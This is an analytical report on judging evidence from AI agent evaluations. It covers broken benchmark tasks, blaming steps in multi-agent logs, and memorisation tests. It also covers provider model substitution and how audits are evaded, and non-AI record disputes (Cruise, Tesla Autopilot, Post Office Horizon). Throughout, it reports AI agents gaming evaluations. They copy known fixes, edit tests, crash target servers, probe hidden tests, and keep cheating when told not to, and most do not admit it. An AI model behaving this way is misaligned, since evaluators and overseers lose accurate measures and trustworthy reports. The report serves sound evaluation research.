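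The rise in the average therefore can't confirm that the tasks were faulty, so the argument depends on the manual check of each task. Some faults seem clear. In one task, a data type error made the grader reject correct actions, and in another, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price. Other faults depend more on interpretation, such as whether an instruction about a "wasted" certificate was too vague to follow.

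Language models would have been a poor substitute for this check. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 tasks, and only 66% of its flags matched the researchers' judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, of which 73% matched.

Amazon AGI's review is better support for the manual check, because Kirgis and colleagues learned of it only after finishing their own. It flagged 20 of the same 25 tasks. Carelessness may explain some of the remaining disagreement, since Kirgis and colleagues list two tasks as having the same fault and Amazon's team flagged only one of them.

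The size of the correction depends on which faults a reader accepts:

| Tasks removed | Tasks left | Average rate of passing all five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20.8% |
| The eight with database or grading errors | 42 | 24% to 25% |
| The 20 that both teams judged faulty | 30 | 33% to 35% |
| All 25 | 25 | 40.0% |

The two middle rows are ranges because the few passes among the removed tasks could have been on any of them. Even counting only the faults that both teams found, the published scores were well below how agents actually do on sound tasks.

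Kirgis and colleagues go further and say that the benchmark under-elicited the agents' capability by nearly half. This assumes that agents would pass the faulty tasks, once repaired, about as often as they pass the others. They might not, because a task can be both broken and hard. Repairing the 25 tasks and rerunning the same 13 agents on them would test the assumption.

### Asking a reader to find the decisive mistake

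Developers often want to know which step made a run fail, especially when several agents work together. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn failure into success. If there are several, they choose the earliest. Suppose one agent copies a wrong date from a website and another later makes a harmless spelling mistake. If correcting the date would lead to the right answer, only the date error is decisive.

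The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from runs of 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts read the logs and named the agent and step responsible for each failure. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled those through discussion.

The researchers then asked language models to find the same agents and steps. One method gave the model the whole log at once. Another showed it one step at a time until it reported a mistake. The third had it choose which half of the log contained the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the exact step. In the logs of Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, the best accuracy for the step was below 9%. Reasoning models such as OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 were also too inaccurate to be useful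 in practice.

These models are old, and newer ones may be much better. The more lasting problem is knowing whether the labels are right. The definition describes an experiment, but the labels come from experts who read the logs and judged how the experiment would have turned out. The definition also allows the later steps to change "to ensure correctness". If someone corrects step 5 and the agents then also avoid a separate mistake at step 20, it isn't clear that step 5 alone caused the failure.

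Each label must also blame one agent and one step, even though the annotators had to check whether a website lacked the information needed or the agent had failed to retrieve it. A reader trained to produce these labels may learn to blame an agent even when the task was broken.

An investigator who has a saved copy of the run can test the diagnosis by resuming it many times from the suspected step, half the time with the mistake corrected and half without. Eight successes in ten runs with the correction and one in ten without it would be convincing, but three successes in ten against one could easily be luck. The uncorrected runs are necessary because agents sometimes recover from a mistake by themselves, so a failure that followed a mistake may have had another cause.

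### When the model is no longer available

All of these tests need the original model, and companies withdraw models regularly. When METR changed its tasks and software, it recalculated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured, partly because some were no longer public. It ran the new tasks on two older models before they became unavailable, but only with the old software.

In the Hugging Face case, the investigators could not run the deactivated internal model, so they could not test whether solvable tasks, different instructions or the absence of a message board would have prevented the attack. Experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol could show whether impossible tasks cause that model to look for ways to cheat, but the internal model might respond differently.

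In the stored runs, the same model worked on many different targets, some of which could not be exploited in the intended way. Comparing its runs on solvable and impossible targets would also be somewhat like an experiment. But this would require transcripts from all the agents, and most of the transcripts the investigators had were ones OpenAI selected because they mentioned the message board's address.

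Suppose 10,000 agents had solvable targets and 100 of them went looking for cheats and found the board, while 5,000 had impossible targets and 500 of them did the same. The rates are 1% and 10%, a risk ratio of 10. In a set that contains only agents that found the board, both rates are 100% and the ratio is 1, which hides the effect.

Even with the internal model restored, a convincing experiment would be expensive. The agents copied each other's methods and recruited each other on the board, so the roughly 700 that joined the attack were not independent trials. Restarting one agent with a solvable task would show only how that agent responds to a board where the attack is already under way. To learn whether impossible tasks caused agents to start the attack, OpenAI would have to run whole groups of agents with and without such tasks, on a network that could not reach anyone else's computers,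 and each group would count as only one trial.

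## Scores and outputs as evidence of cheating, memorised answers or a swapped model

An investigator who can't re-run a model and has no transcripts may still have its scores and submitted answers. If there are transcripts but too many to read, these results can help the investigator decide which to read first. Several patterns in results can point to cheating or memorised answers, but each can also have an innocent cause.

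| Pattern | Innocent explanation | Direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Success after very few steps | The task was easy, or its description pointed to the fault | Look for commands that fetched a known answer |
| Hard tasks solved while easy ones fail | Chance, or ratings based on what people find hard | Repeat the tasks and read the hard successes |
| A lower score on newly written items | The new items are harder | Give both sets to people or to older models |
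| An answer nearly identical to the published one | There is only one sensible answer | Block access to the published answer and re-run |
| Code that passes every test but fails human review | The tests cover only part of the job | Write more tests |

An investigator can easily find short successful runs by counting tool calls. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Vaughan, 2026) describes experiments in which some models went to the stored solution after hardly any exploration and submitted a correct answer. A run of three tool calls is suspicious if other agents needed 40 to solve the same task, but not if they needed four.

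Solving some hard tasks while failing some easy ones is weaker evidence. Suppose an honest agent has an 80% chance of solving each of ten easy tasks and a 20% chance of solving each of ten hard ones. It will solve at least one hard task and fail at least one easy task about 80% of the time.

Code that fails human review is also common without cheating. When METR ran an agent on a few real software tasks, the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

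### Confirming that agents cheated

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old evaluation logs for cheating and published the results in December 2025. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how it works in practice, so that the score loses its meaning. An investigator can apply this definition without knowing what the model intended, because it depends on the evaluator's intent.

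In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three language models read each transcript along with the task's intended solution and the original score. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept detections with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case in which cheating seemed to have produced a success.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of logs |
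|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read newer versions of the code they had to fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or added code that only satisfied the tests | 0.2% |
| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench | Crashed the target server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

The human check makes false alarms unlikely, but the reviewers may have missed cases, so the percentages are minimums. They are also averages over several models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, CAISI had one run per task from each of five models. The search found five cases of code that only satisfied the tests, all from o4-mini, which is 1% of that model's 498 runs.

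An investigator with only the scores could have suspected cheating on CVE-Bench, because weaker models were solving tasks that should have been beyond them. CAISI found that several models had used loopholes in the same few tasks. In one task, an agent had to send a specially written request that would trap a server in an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent a continuous stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader accepted this.

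Scores can't show failed attempts to cheat, which were much more common than successful ones. Every model in CAISI's Cybench logs tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and no guess succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited test files at least once, but the scoring system restores those files before grading.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* measures attempts directly and reports that every model in its analysis sometimes tried to cheat on hacking exercises without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%. AISI used a language model to find the attempts and tested it on cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how many cases it missed. AISI's rates are still minimums, and we can't compare them with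 CAISI's percentages, which count successful attempts.

Asking the models would not have been a good substitute. They didn't consistently admit to the attempts, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often didn't mention the cheating either. This is a problem for methods that rely on reasoning text, including the one METR used in 2025 to detect and catalogue reward hacking in its own evaluations.

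METR found far higher rates on some tasks, however. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a table from METR's June 2025 report in which o3 reward-hacked in 80% of runs with the original prompt. The rate was still 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat", 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the designer had probably intended, and 70% when the prompt said that the work would help research on Alzheimer's disease.

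All the figures are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 runs per prompt. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the 70% figure runs from 46% to 88%, and the differences between prompts may be due to chance. But the table is good evidence that o3 kept cheating on this task even when clearly told not to, so a simple misunderstanding of the rules is unlikely to explain the cheating.

### Fixes copied from a repository's history

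In SWE-bench, an agent tries to fix a bug that a project's developers have already fixed. It works in a copy of the project's repository, which holds the code and a history of saved changes. If that history includes later changes, the agent can find the developers' fix and copy it. CAISI found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes viewed later changes, but never the official fix for the bug it was working on.

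Newer agents used the loophole much more. In June 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor published Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study of a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. An auditing agent read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max without seeing which had passed, and judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known fix. The model had found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and had taken it from the repository's history in 9%.

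Cursor then removed the history, blocked most internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.6 fell by less than a percentage point. The re-run is better evidence than the auditor's labels because it doesn't depend on anybody's reading of a transcript. Jain also gives no error rate for those labels. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation, but the small change for Opus 4.6 suggests that this effect was minor.

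An agent that copies a fix might have been able to write one itself. Retrieved fixes account for 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's 87.1% score, or about 55 percentage points. If it had been unable to solve any of those bugs itself, its score would have fallen to about 32%. Its score fell only to 73%, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of them, assuming that it still solved the others.

Copying can still change which model scores higher. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scored 79.2% and Opus 4.6 scored 76.3% at its highest setting. After Cursor restricted access, Composer scored 71.6% and Opus 76.1%. CAISI (2025) warns that loopholes in a benchmark can have this effect, because they penalise models that do what the evaluator intended.

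Evaluators have since blocked some of these routes. SWE-bench now removes later changes from its copies of repositories, but Cursor used copies made before this fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a stricter set-up that removes all history after the bug report and allows no network access. Cursor's restricted version still lets agents download packages from approved registries. In CAISI's logs, o3 used a package manager to install a newer version of the library it was supposed to fix, then read the corrected code. If that was still possible in Cursor's set-up, even 73% is too high.

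### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold (METR, 2026). In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

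METR calculated the time horizon under three rules for the runs with cheating.

| Runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Question the rule answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long are the tasks it completes within the rules, when it has chances to break them? |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How well does it do in the runs where METR detected no cheating? |
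| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | How long are the tasks on which it gets a passing score by any means? |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly, and gets a passing score on the other four by cheating. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if they are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. These differences can greatly change a measure that depends on where the success rate crosses 50%.

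An employer who needs working software would care most about the first rule, which is METR's standard one. The third rule matters to someone who wants to know what the model can achieve when nobody enforces the task's rules, although a cheat that works on a benchmark may not work elsewhere.

Excluding the runs with cheating is fair only if cheating is unrelated to difficulty. If a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, the remaining runs will be the ones that were going well. The exclusions also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so even without cheating there would have been little data to distinguish 71 hours from 270.

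None of the rules measures how the model would have done if it had been unable to cheat. If METR caught all the cheating, that figure probably lies between the first and third estimates. Such a range can be wide. In Cursor's results, Opus 4.8 Max gets about 32% if retrieved fixes count as failures and 87% if they count as successes, and it got 73% in the re-run. METR would need to close the loopholes and re-run its tasks to find the equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

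METR does not consider any of its three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. This judgment is reasonable, but it relies partly on the developer's numbers. OpenAI also had to approve the public summary, though METR says this review did not change its conclusions or tone.

### Memorised answers

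A model can also score well because its training data contained the benchmark's answers. Memorisation is harder to see in a transcript than a web search, because the model may just write the right answer. Investigators therefore compare its performance on material it could have memorised with its performance on similar material it could not.

The simplest comparison uses newly written problems. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 published problems and 60 of 100 new ones. The 95% interval for the drop runs from about −3 to 23 percentage points, so there may be no real drop. A reliable drop could still mean the new problems are harder. To check, an investigator can give both sets to people who haven't seen either, or to models trained before the older set came out.

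Cursor's study suggests that looking up published fixes can be mistaken for memorisation. Opus 4.8 Max lost 14 points when Cursor changed only the environment, which had no effect on what the model had memorised. A gap of that size between its unrestricted scores on old and newly found bugs could therefore come entirely from lookups, and an investigator could easily blame the training data instead. Blocking access to the fixes before comparing scores removes this explanation. The model's remaining score of 73% may still include some memorised fixes, which Cursor's experiment could not detect.

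CAISI points out that an agent can find answers online even when a benchmark is newer than the model. Good results on very recent items therefore make memorisation unlikely but don't rule out cheating.

Other tests check whether a model can produce text that it could hardly produce without having seen it. An investigator can supply the first half of a problem and ask the model to continue. If it reproduces a long and unusual passage word for word, the passage was almost certainly in its training data. The answer may not have been, since websites may have copied only the question. Failure on the test proves little, because a model may have memorised an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

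For software benchmarks, an investigator can show the model a bug report without the code and ask which file needs to change. A correct answer can be a sign of memorisation, but the report may mention a function that reveals the file, and a model can know the layout of a popular project without having seen the benchmark. Repeating the test with other bugs from the same project helps separate these explanations. If the model does equally well on bugs outside the benchmark, it probably knows the project in general.

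Another test uses the order of the questions. An investigator measures the probability the model assigns to the questions in their published order and in 99 random orders. If the published order gets the highest probability, the model may have been trained on the benchmark file. Provided that the published order is arbitrary, a model that wasn't trained on the file has a one in 100 chance of producing this result. That false alarm rate doesn't hold if the file runs from easy to hard or groups questions by topic. The test can also miss a model that was trained on the questions in a different order, and it needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

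CAISI's logs provide a small piece of evidence against memorisation. If a model had guessed a Cybench flag correctly without working on the challenge, that would have been a strong sign of memorisation or a leak. All the recorded guesses failed, which suggests that the models had not memorised those flags well enough to use them.

### Whether a provider served the model it named

Most evaluators reach models through an API, an online service that takes a prompt and returns text. The log usually records the name of the model the evaluator requested. If the provider used another model without telling the evaluator, a complete and unaltered log can still list the wrong model for the answers.

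An auditor can test whether an API runs the model its provider claims, even without access to the provider's systems. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample problem. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each, with the same settings. One answer from each is not enough, because models choose their words partly at random. But if both sources run the same model, their answers should vary in the same way.

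To compare them, the auditor counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt contain the same token. If S is the average of this count over many pairs, the distance between the two sources is:

distance = S(trusted, trusted) + S(API, API) − 2 × S(trusted, API)

If two trusted answers match at 12 positions on average, two API answers also match at 12, and a trusted answer matches an API answer at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. To test whether chance could produce a distance of 6, the auditor can mix all the answers together, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance of 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the sources differ. This threshold keeps the false alarm rate at about 5%.

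Gao and colleagues tested the method on models they had altered themselves. Some were quantised, meaning their numbers were stored less precisely to save money, and others added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to their text. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected the change 77.4% of the time in the median case. It detected the mildest quantisation, to 16-bit numbers, much less often. When the researchers swapped in a completely different model, the test nearly always detected it. The exceptions were swaps within the Llama family, such as replacing the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with the 8-billion one, which it detected about three quarters of the time. This weakness matters because using a smaller model from the same family is an obvious way for a provider to save money.

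In the summer of 2024, researchers applied the test to 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 each, and it flagged 11. If every service had run the original model unchanged, a 5% false alarm rate would have produced one or two flags, so most of the 11 differences were probably real. They don't show that anyone swapped a model, because quantisation, a watermark or a software mistake could also change the answers. Some services' answers differed more from the original model's than a different model's would have, but a badly configured copy of the right model could also produce a large difference.

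*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines three ways a provider could avoid detection. It could quantise the model, randomly mix answers from the real model and a substitute, or recognise an auditor's benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. Mixing is effective against Gao and colleagues' test because the distance it measures is proportional to the square of the substituted share. If a provider sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, the distance is a hundredth of what it would be for a full swap, and the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the substitution. Auditors can make the test harder to recognise by using ordinary prompts from their own work, but this doesn't make mixing easier to detect.

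*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) offers a newer method meant to resist such evasion. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the auditor takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then ranks the API's answer among them by the probability the local copy assigns to its tokens. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. If the API's answers rank near the bottom too often, something has changed. The auditor needs the local model's probabilities, so the method doesn't suit models with private weights. Gao and colleagues' test needs only text, so an auditor can use the developer's official API as the trusted source.

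Fingerprinting tries to identify which model is answering by using prompts that different models tend to answer differently. It can suggest a specific substitute, but it fails to detect quantised versions of the right model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used it to audit "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. They then tested 24 endpoints from three of the most popular services, with each endpoint offering one named model. Eleven endpoints failed the fingerprint test, and another three were noticeably far from the official model.

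On MedQA, a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three resellers. A faulty connection could lower a score, so this gap alone doesn't prove a substitution. The fingerprints make substitution more likely for some endpoints, but the researchers treat them as supporting evidence because the method is probabilistic. They draw no conclusion about what the operators intended.

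The three resellers may also have scored nearly the same because they shared a supplier or a fault, in which case they are not three independent cases. The audit can't show which model produced the results in any of the 187 papers, since an endpoint may have changed between the experiments and the test. An evaluator who has to use such a service should therefore mix test prompts into the evaluation itself and keep the answers.

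## Log-based findings tested by video, recovered data and courts

Investigators of AI agents can rarely check their conclusions against the event itself. This is possible more often with road crashes and court cases, because there may be video, a damaged car, or a judge who can order a company to hand over its files. In the cases below, a robotaxi company, a carmaker and the British Post Office each relied on system records, and stronger evidence later contradicted or complicated their accounts.

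### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the media. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) summarises Exponent's main finding. The car correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle, but it classified its collision with her as a side impact, so it pulled over. It also failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and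 dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

The car's left-side camera recorded the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors, so the error arose when the software processed their data. An investigator who read only the car's classification of events would have found a side impact followed by the planned response, and could have concluded that the system had worked as intended.

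Cruise's early account to regulators failed for a different reason: it was true but incomplete. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise told some regulators the car had stopped after hitting the woman, but left out that it then dragged her. Cruise played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging in several meetings. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports Quinn Emanuel's findings that transmission problems prevented or hindered regulators from seeing the dragging and that Cruise's staff did not mention it aloud.

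According to Luu's summary of the Quinn Emanuel report, California's Department of Motor Vehicles remembered the meeting differently and claims that the video it saw covered only part of the accident. Officials would remember the same thing whether the connection was poor or the video was shortened, so their recollection can't show which happened, though a recording of the meeting might. Either way, the department had not learned the most important fact from Cruise's staff, and it suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

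Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it reviewed did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. The legal scholar Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. The firm did not find Cruise innocent, however, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report about the crash and accepted a $500,000 fine in an agreement with US prosecutors.

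The two commissioned reports are still the most detailed public record of the case, and Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, based his analysis on them. However, Exponent's 86-page report is partly redacted, so outsiders can check its reasoning only in the parts Cruise chose to disclose.

### Autopilot switching off before impact

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 driver-assistance system, meaning it steers the car and controls its speed while the driver supervises. In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating crashes in which Teslas had hit stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA found that, across 16 crashes with emergency or road maintenance vehicles, Autopilot stopped controlling the car an average of less than one second before the first impact. Collision warnings came on just before impact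 in most of these crashes, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half.

NHTSA gave an average, which doesn't show that Autopilot aborted control within the last second in every crash. If Autopilot had switched off 0.2 seconds before impact in 15 crashes and ten seconds before in the sixteenth, the average would still be about 0.8 seconds. The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems* misreads the average as at least 16 separate instances of Autopilot aborting control within the last second.

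Even so, the average undermines a simple count of crashes with the system engaged. A log may correctly list Autopilot as off at the moment of impact, but that doesn't show that the human had been driving. A driver who gets control back less than a second before impact can do very little.

Suppose that in 100 crashes, a driving system was still on at impact in 30, had switched off within the last second in ten, and had switched off about 20 seconds earlier in five. It had not been on at all in the final half-minute of the other 55. The count depends on the rule:

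| Crashes that count as "engaged" | Number |
|---|---|
| System on at the moment of impact | 30 |
| System on at some point in the last second | 40 |
| System on at some point in the last 30 seconds | 45 |

The strictest rule leaves out a quarter of the crashes in the second row. The loosest rule includes five in which the driver had 20 seconds to take over, which is usually plenty. None of the three counts shows how many crashes the system caused. Calculating a crash rate would also require the distance driven with the system on.

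NHTSA's finding doesn't show that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off to escape blame. A system that reaches the limits of what it can handle would also hand over late, and a driver who brakes at the last moment can switch it off. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need the code that triggers a handover, or at least the logged reason for each one.

The same kind of data can also show how drivers responded. In a later analysis of 109 crashes, NHTSA estimated that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before 59 of them (54%). For 135 incidents, investigators used Tesla's vehicle logs and event data recorders, which store a car's speed and control inputs around the time of a crash. In 82% of those incidents, the driver did not brake or braked less than one second before the crash.

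The figures suggest that many drivers were not watching the road. But a brake record is indirect evidence of attention, because a driver may watch a hazard approach and trust the car to stop. Video of the driver's face would be more direct evidence. Whether drivers looked away or trusted the car too much affects what to fix, since better monitoring may help with a driver who looks away but won't correct a false belief about what Autopilot can do.

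### Changes in crash-reporting rules

NHTSA's 2021 reporting order covers certain crashes in which an automated driving system or Level 2 assistance was active at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. A handover in the last second before impact therefore doesn't remove a crash from the data. The reports include crashes to which the system did not contribute, so an analyst has to treat the reports as cases to investigate.

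NHTSA has since relaxed other parts of the order. Since June 2025, companies have had five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and a crash with Level 2 assistance no longer requires a report merely because the car needed towing. If reported crashes fell after that date, an analyst would need to exclude the tow-only crashes from the earlier figures before concluding that the systems had become safer.

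Comparisons between manufacturers have a similar problem. The Drive's headline is accurate about the number of reports, but Tesla had many cars with Autopilot on the road, and they sent crash data to the company automatically. A manufacturer that hears about crashes only when customers complain will report fewer of them, even if its cars crash just as often. Tesla's data also had gaps, because the company mostly received it from crashes violent enough to set off an airbag or similar device.

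### Missing data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when it hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla.

Part of the dispute was about what had happened to the car's data. According to the plaintiffs, the car sent a package of crash data to Tesla within minutes, but Tesla said for years that it could not find the package. An expert working for the plaintiffs then recovered data from the car's computer showing that the package had existed, and Tesla later found it on its servers. The plaintiffs used the data to argue about what the car had detected before the impact.

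If that account is right, the mistake was treating a failed search as evidence that the data didn't exist. The car's computer was a second source that happened to survive. But a recovered file doesn't show why the company failed to produce it. Poor record-keeping, a careless search or deliberate concealment could each explain that. To distinguish them, a court would need to know who searched, where they looked and what they found.

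In 2025, the jury found Tesla partly responsible. The defence law firm WSHB puts the award against the company at more than $240 million, of which $200 million was punitive damages. Expert Institute gives a total of $329 million, which includes compensation not assigned to Tesla. The jury set compensation at about $129 million and held Tesla responsible for a third of it, or about $43 million, in addition to the punitive damages.

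The verdict concerns liability for the crash and doesn't settle whether Tesla hid anything. Tesla asked for a new trial partly on the grounds that the judge should not have admitted the data-related evidence. It also objected to evidence about Elon Musk's statements and other accidents. In the passages that Expert Institute quotes, Tesla complains that the plaintiffs' lawyers repeatedly went beyond the limits the court had tried to set on their use of such material. Tesla also stressed that the driver had admitted behaving recklessly.

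These objections deserve some weight, because a jury that believes a company concealed data may punish it for that, even if the data is weak evidence of what caused the crash. Tesla's appeal was still before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, in July 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief in support of overturning the judgment.

### Horizon shortfalls as proof of theft

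Horizon is accounting software, not an AI system. The British Post Office used it in its branches, with support from the technology company Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who ran many of these branches as their own businesses, had to explain any gap between the cash total Horizon showed and the cash they counted. When they couldn't, the Post Office often treated the gap as a debt or a crime, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of subpostmasters.

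Suppose Horizon's records show that a branch should hold £30,000 in cash, but the subpostmaster counts £26,000. Somebody may have stolen £4,000, the staff may have miscounted, or Horizon may have recorded a £4,000 cash deposit twice, making the expected total too high. The records would show the same discrepancy in each case. The Post Office inferred from such discrepancies that money was missing and that the subpostmaster had taken it.

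A group of 555 subpostmasters challenged the Post Office in the High Court, which agreed to resolve a set of technical questions before the main claims went further. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, these included whether faults in Horizon could cause discrepancies in branch accounts, how robust the system was, and who could access it remotely. Mr Justice Fraser answered the questions on 16 December 2019 in what became known as the Horizon Issues judgment.

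He found that faults could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. The original version of Horizon was far from robust, and its 2010 replacement also had significant faults, although later versions were better. Fujitsu staff could also change branch data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, sometimes making it look as if the subpostmaster had made the change. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists the faults and the years they affected branches.

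The Post Office's case therefore failed for two reasons. A recorded transaction might never have taken place, and somebody else might have made a transaction recorded under a subpostmaster's name. A tamper-evident log would not have solved the first problem, because it would have preserved the record of the duplicate deposit.

A system's general reliability is also a poor guide to whether a particular shortfall is real. Suppose that, out of 10,000 branches, software faults create a false shortfall in 100 and theft creates a real one in 50. Horizon's accounts would be free of false shortfalls in 99% of branches, but a prosecutor who assumed theft from a shortfall alone, because the system is usually right, would be wrong in 100 of 150 cases.

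The evidence that changed the case came largely from inside Fujitsu. Its engineers had kept records of known errors, and a former employee, Richard Roll, described how staff had altered branch data. The subpostmasters could have inspected their own branch reports for years without discovering those errors or alterations. By 30 September 2026, the redress schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

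### The presumption that computers work

English law made Horizon's records harder to challenge. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a statement from a computer to show that the machine had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the statement. Parliament repealed the section on the Law Commission's advice without replacing it, which left courts in England and Wales with a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly.

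A defendant can rebut the presumption. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if the defence shows the software may have malfunctioned, the other side must prove that it was working. Showing a possible malfunction is the difficult step. A subpostmaster needed evidence of a fault to make the Post Office prove that Horizon worked, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

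Section 69 might not have saved the subpostmasters. The Post Office could have called a witness who sincerely believed that Horizon worked, and a court might have accepted that testimony. But the defence would at least have had a specific statement to question. The UK government thinks reform today could similarly leave defendants better equipped to examine computer evidence.

The call for evidence ran from January to April 2025 and proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, including AI output. The reform would exclude breathalyser readings and material that a device merely captures, such as text messages, photographs and video. An agent's log would be hard to classify under this rule, because a language model generates the agent's messages and the harness then captures them, much as a phone stores texts. In the invented run, the test program generated the line "14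 passed" and the harness then captured it. A court might have to apply different rules to different lines of the same transcript, or even decide that one line belongs in both categories.

Members of the House of Lords tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. They first debated the reform in committee in February 2026, as Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. A revised amendment would have abolished the presumption and allowed computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. The Conservative peer Lord Keen supported the change, citing the Post Office scandal and the growing use of AI.

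Baroness Chakrabarti, who had proposed the amendment, withdrew it on 10 March 2026, so the presumption remained in place. Lord Arbuthnot, another supporter, had met the minister and got the impression that she wanted to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which wouldn't require a new Act. Hansard reports that he also described a letter from her about other countries, including France, where digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and Germany, where systems must meet formal test protocols.

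Even if the presumption survived, new court rules could help considerably by requiring prosecutors to hand over records of the system's known errors at the start of a case. Defendants would then have the evidence they need to rebut the presumption. But a rule that only gave them a chance to object would leave them in much the same position as the subpostmasters.

### Who held the evidence

In each case, the organisation with the most to lose also controlled most of the records.

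| Case | Who held the records | What brought out the contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Cruise | The car's own video, regulators' questions and two commissioned reports |
| Autopilot crashes | Tesla, with some data in the cars | A federal investigation |
| *Benavides* | Tesla, with some data in the car | A lawsuit and an expert's examination of the car's computer |
| Horizon | The Post Office and Fujitsu | A group lawsuit, internal error records and a former engineer |

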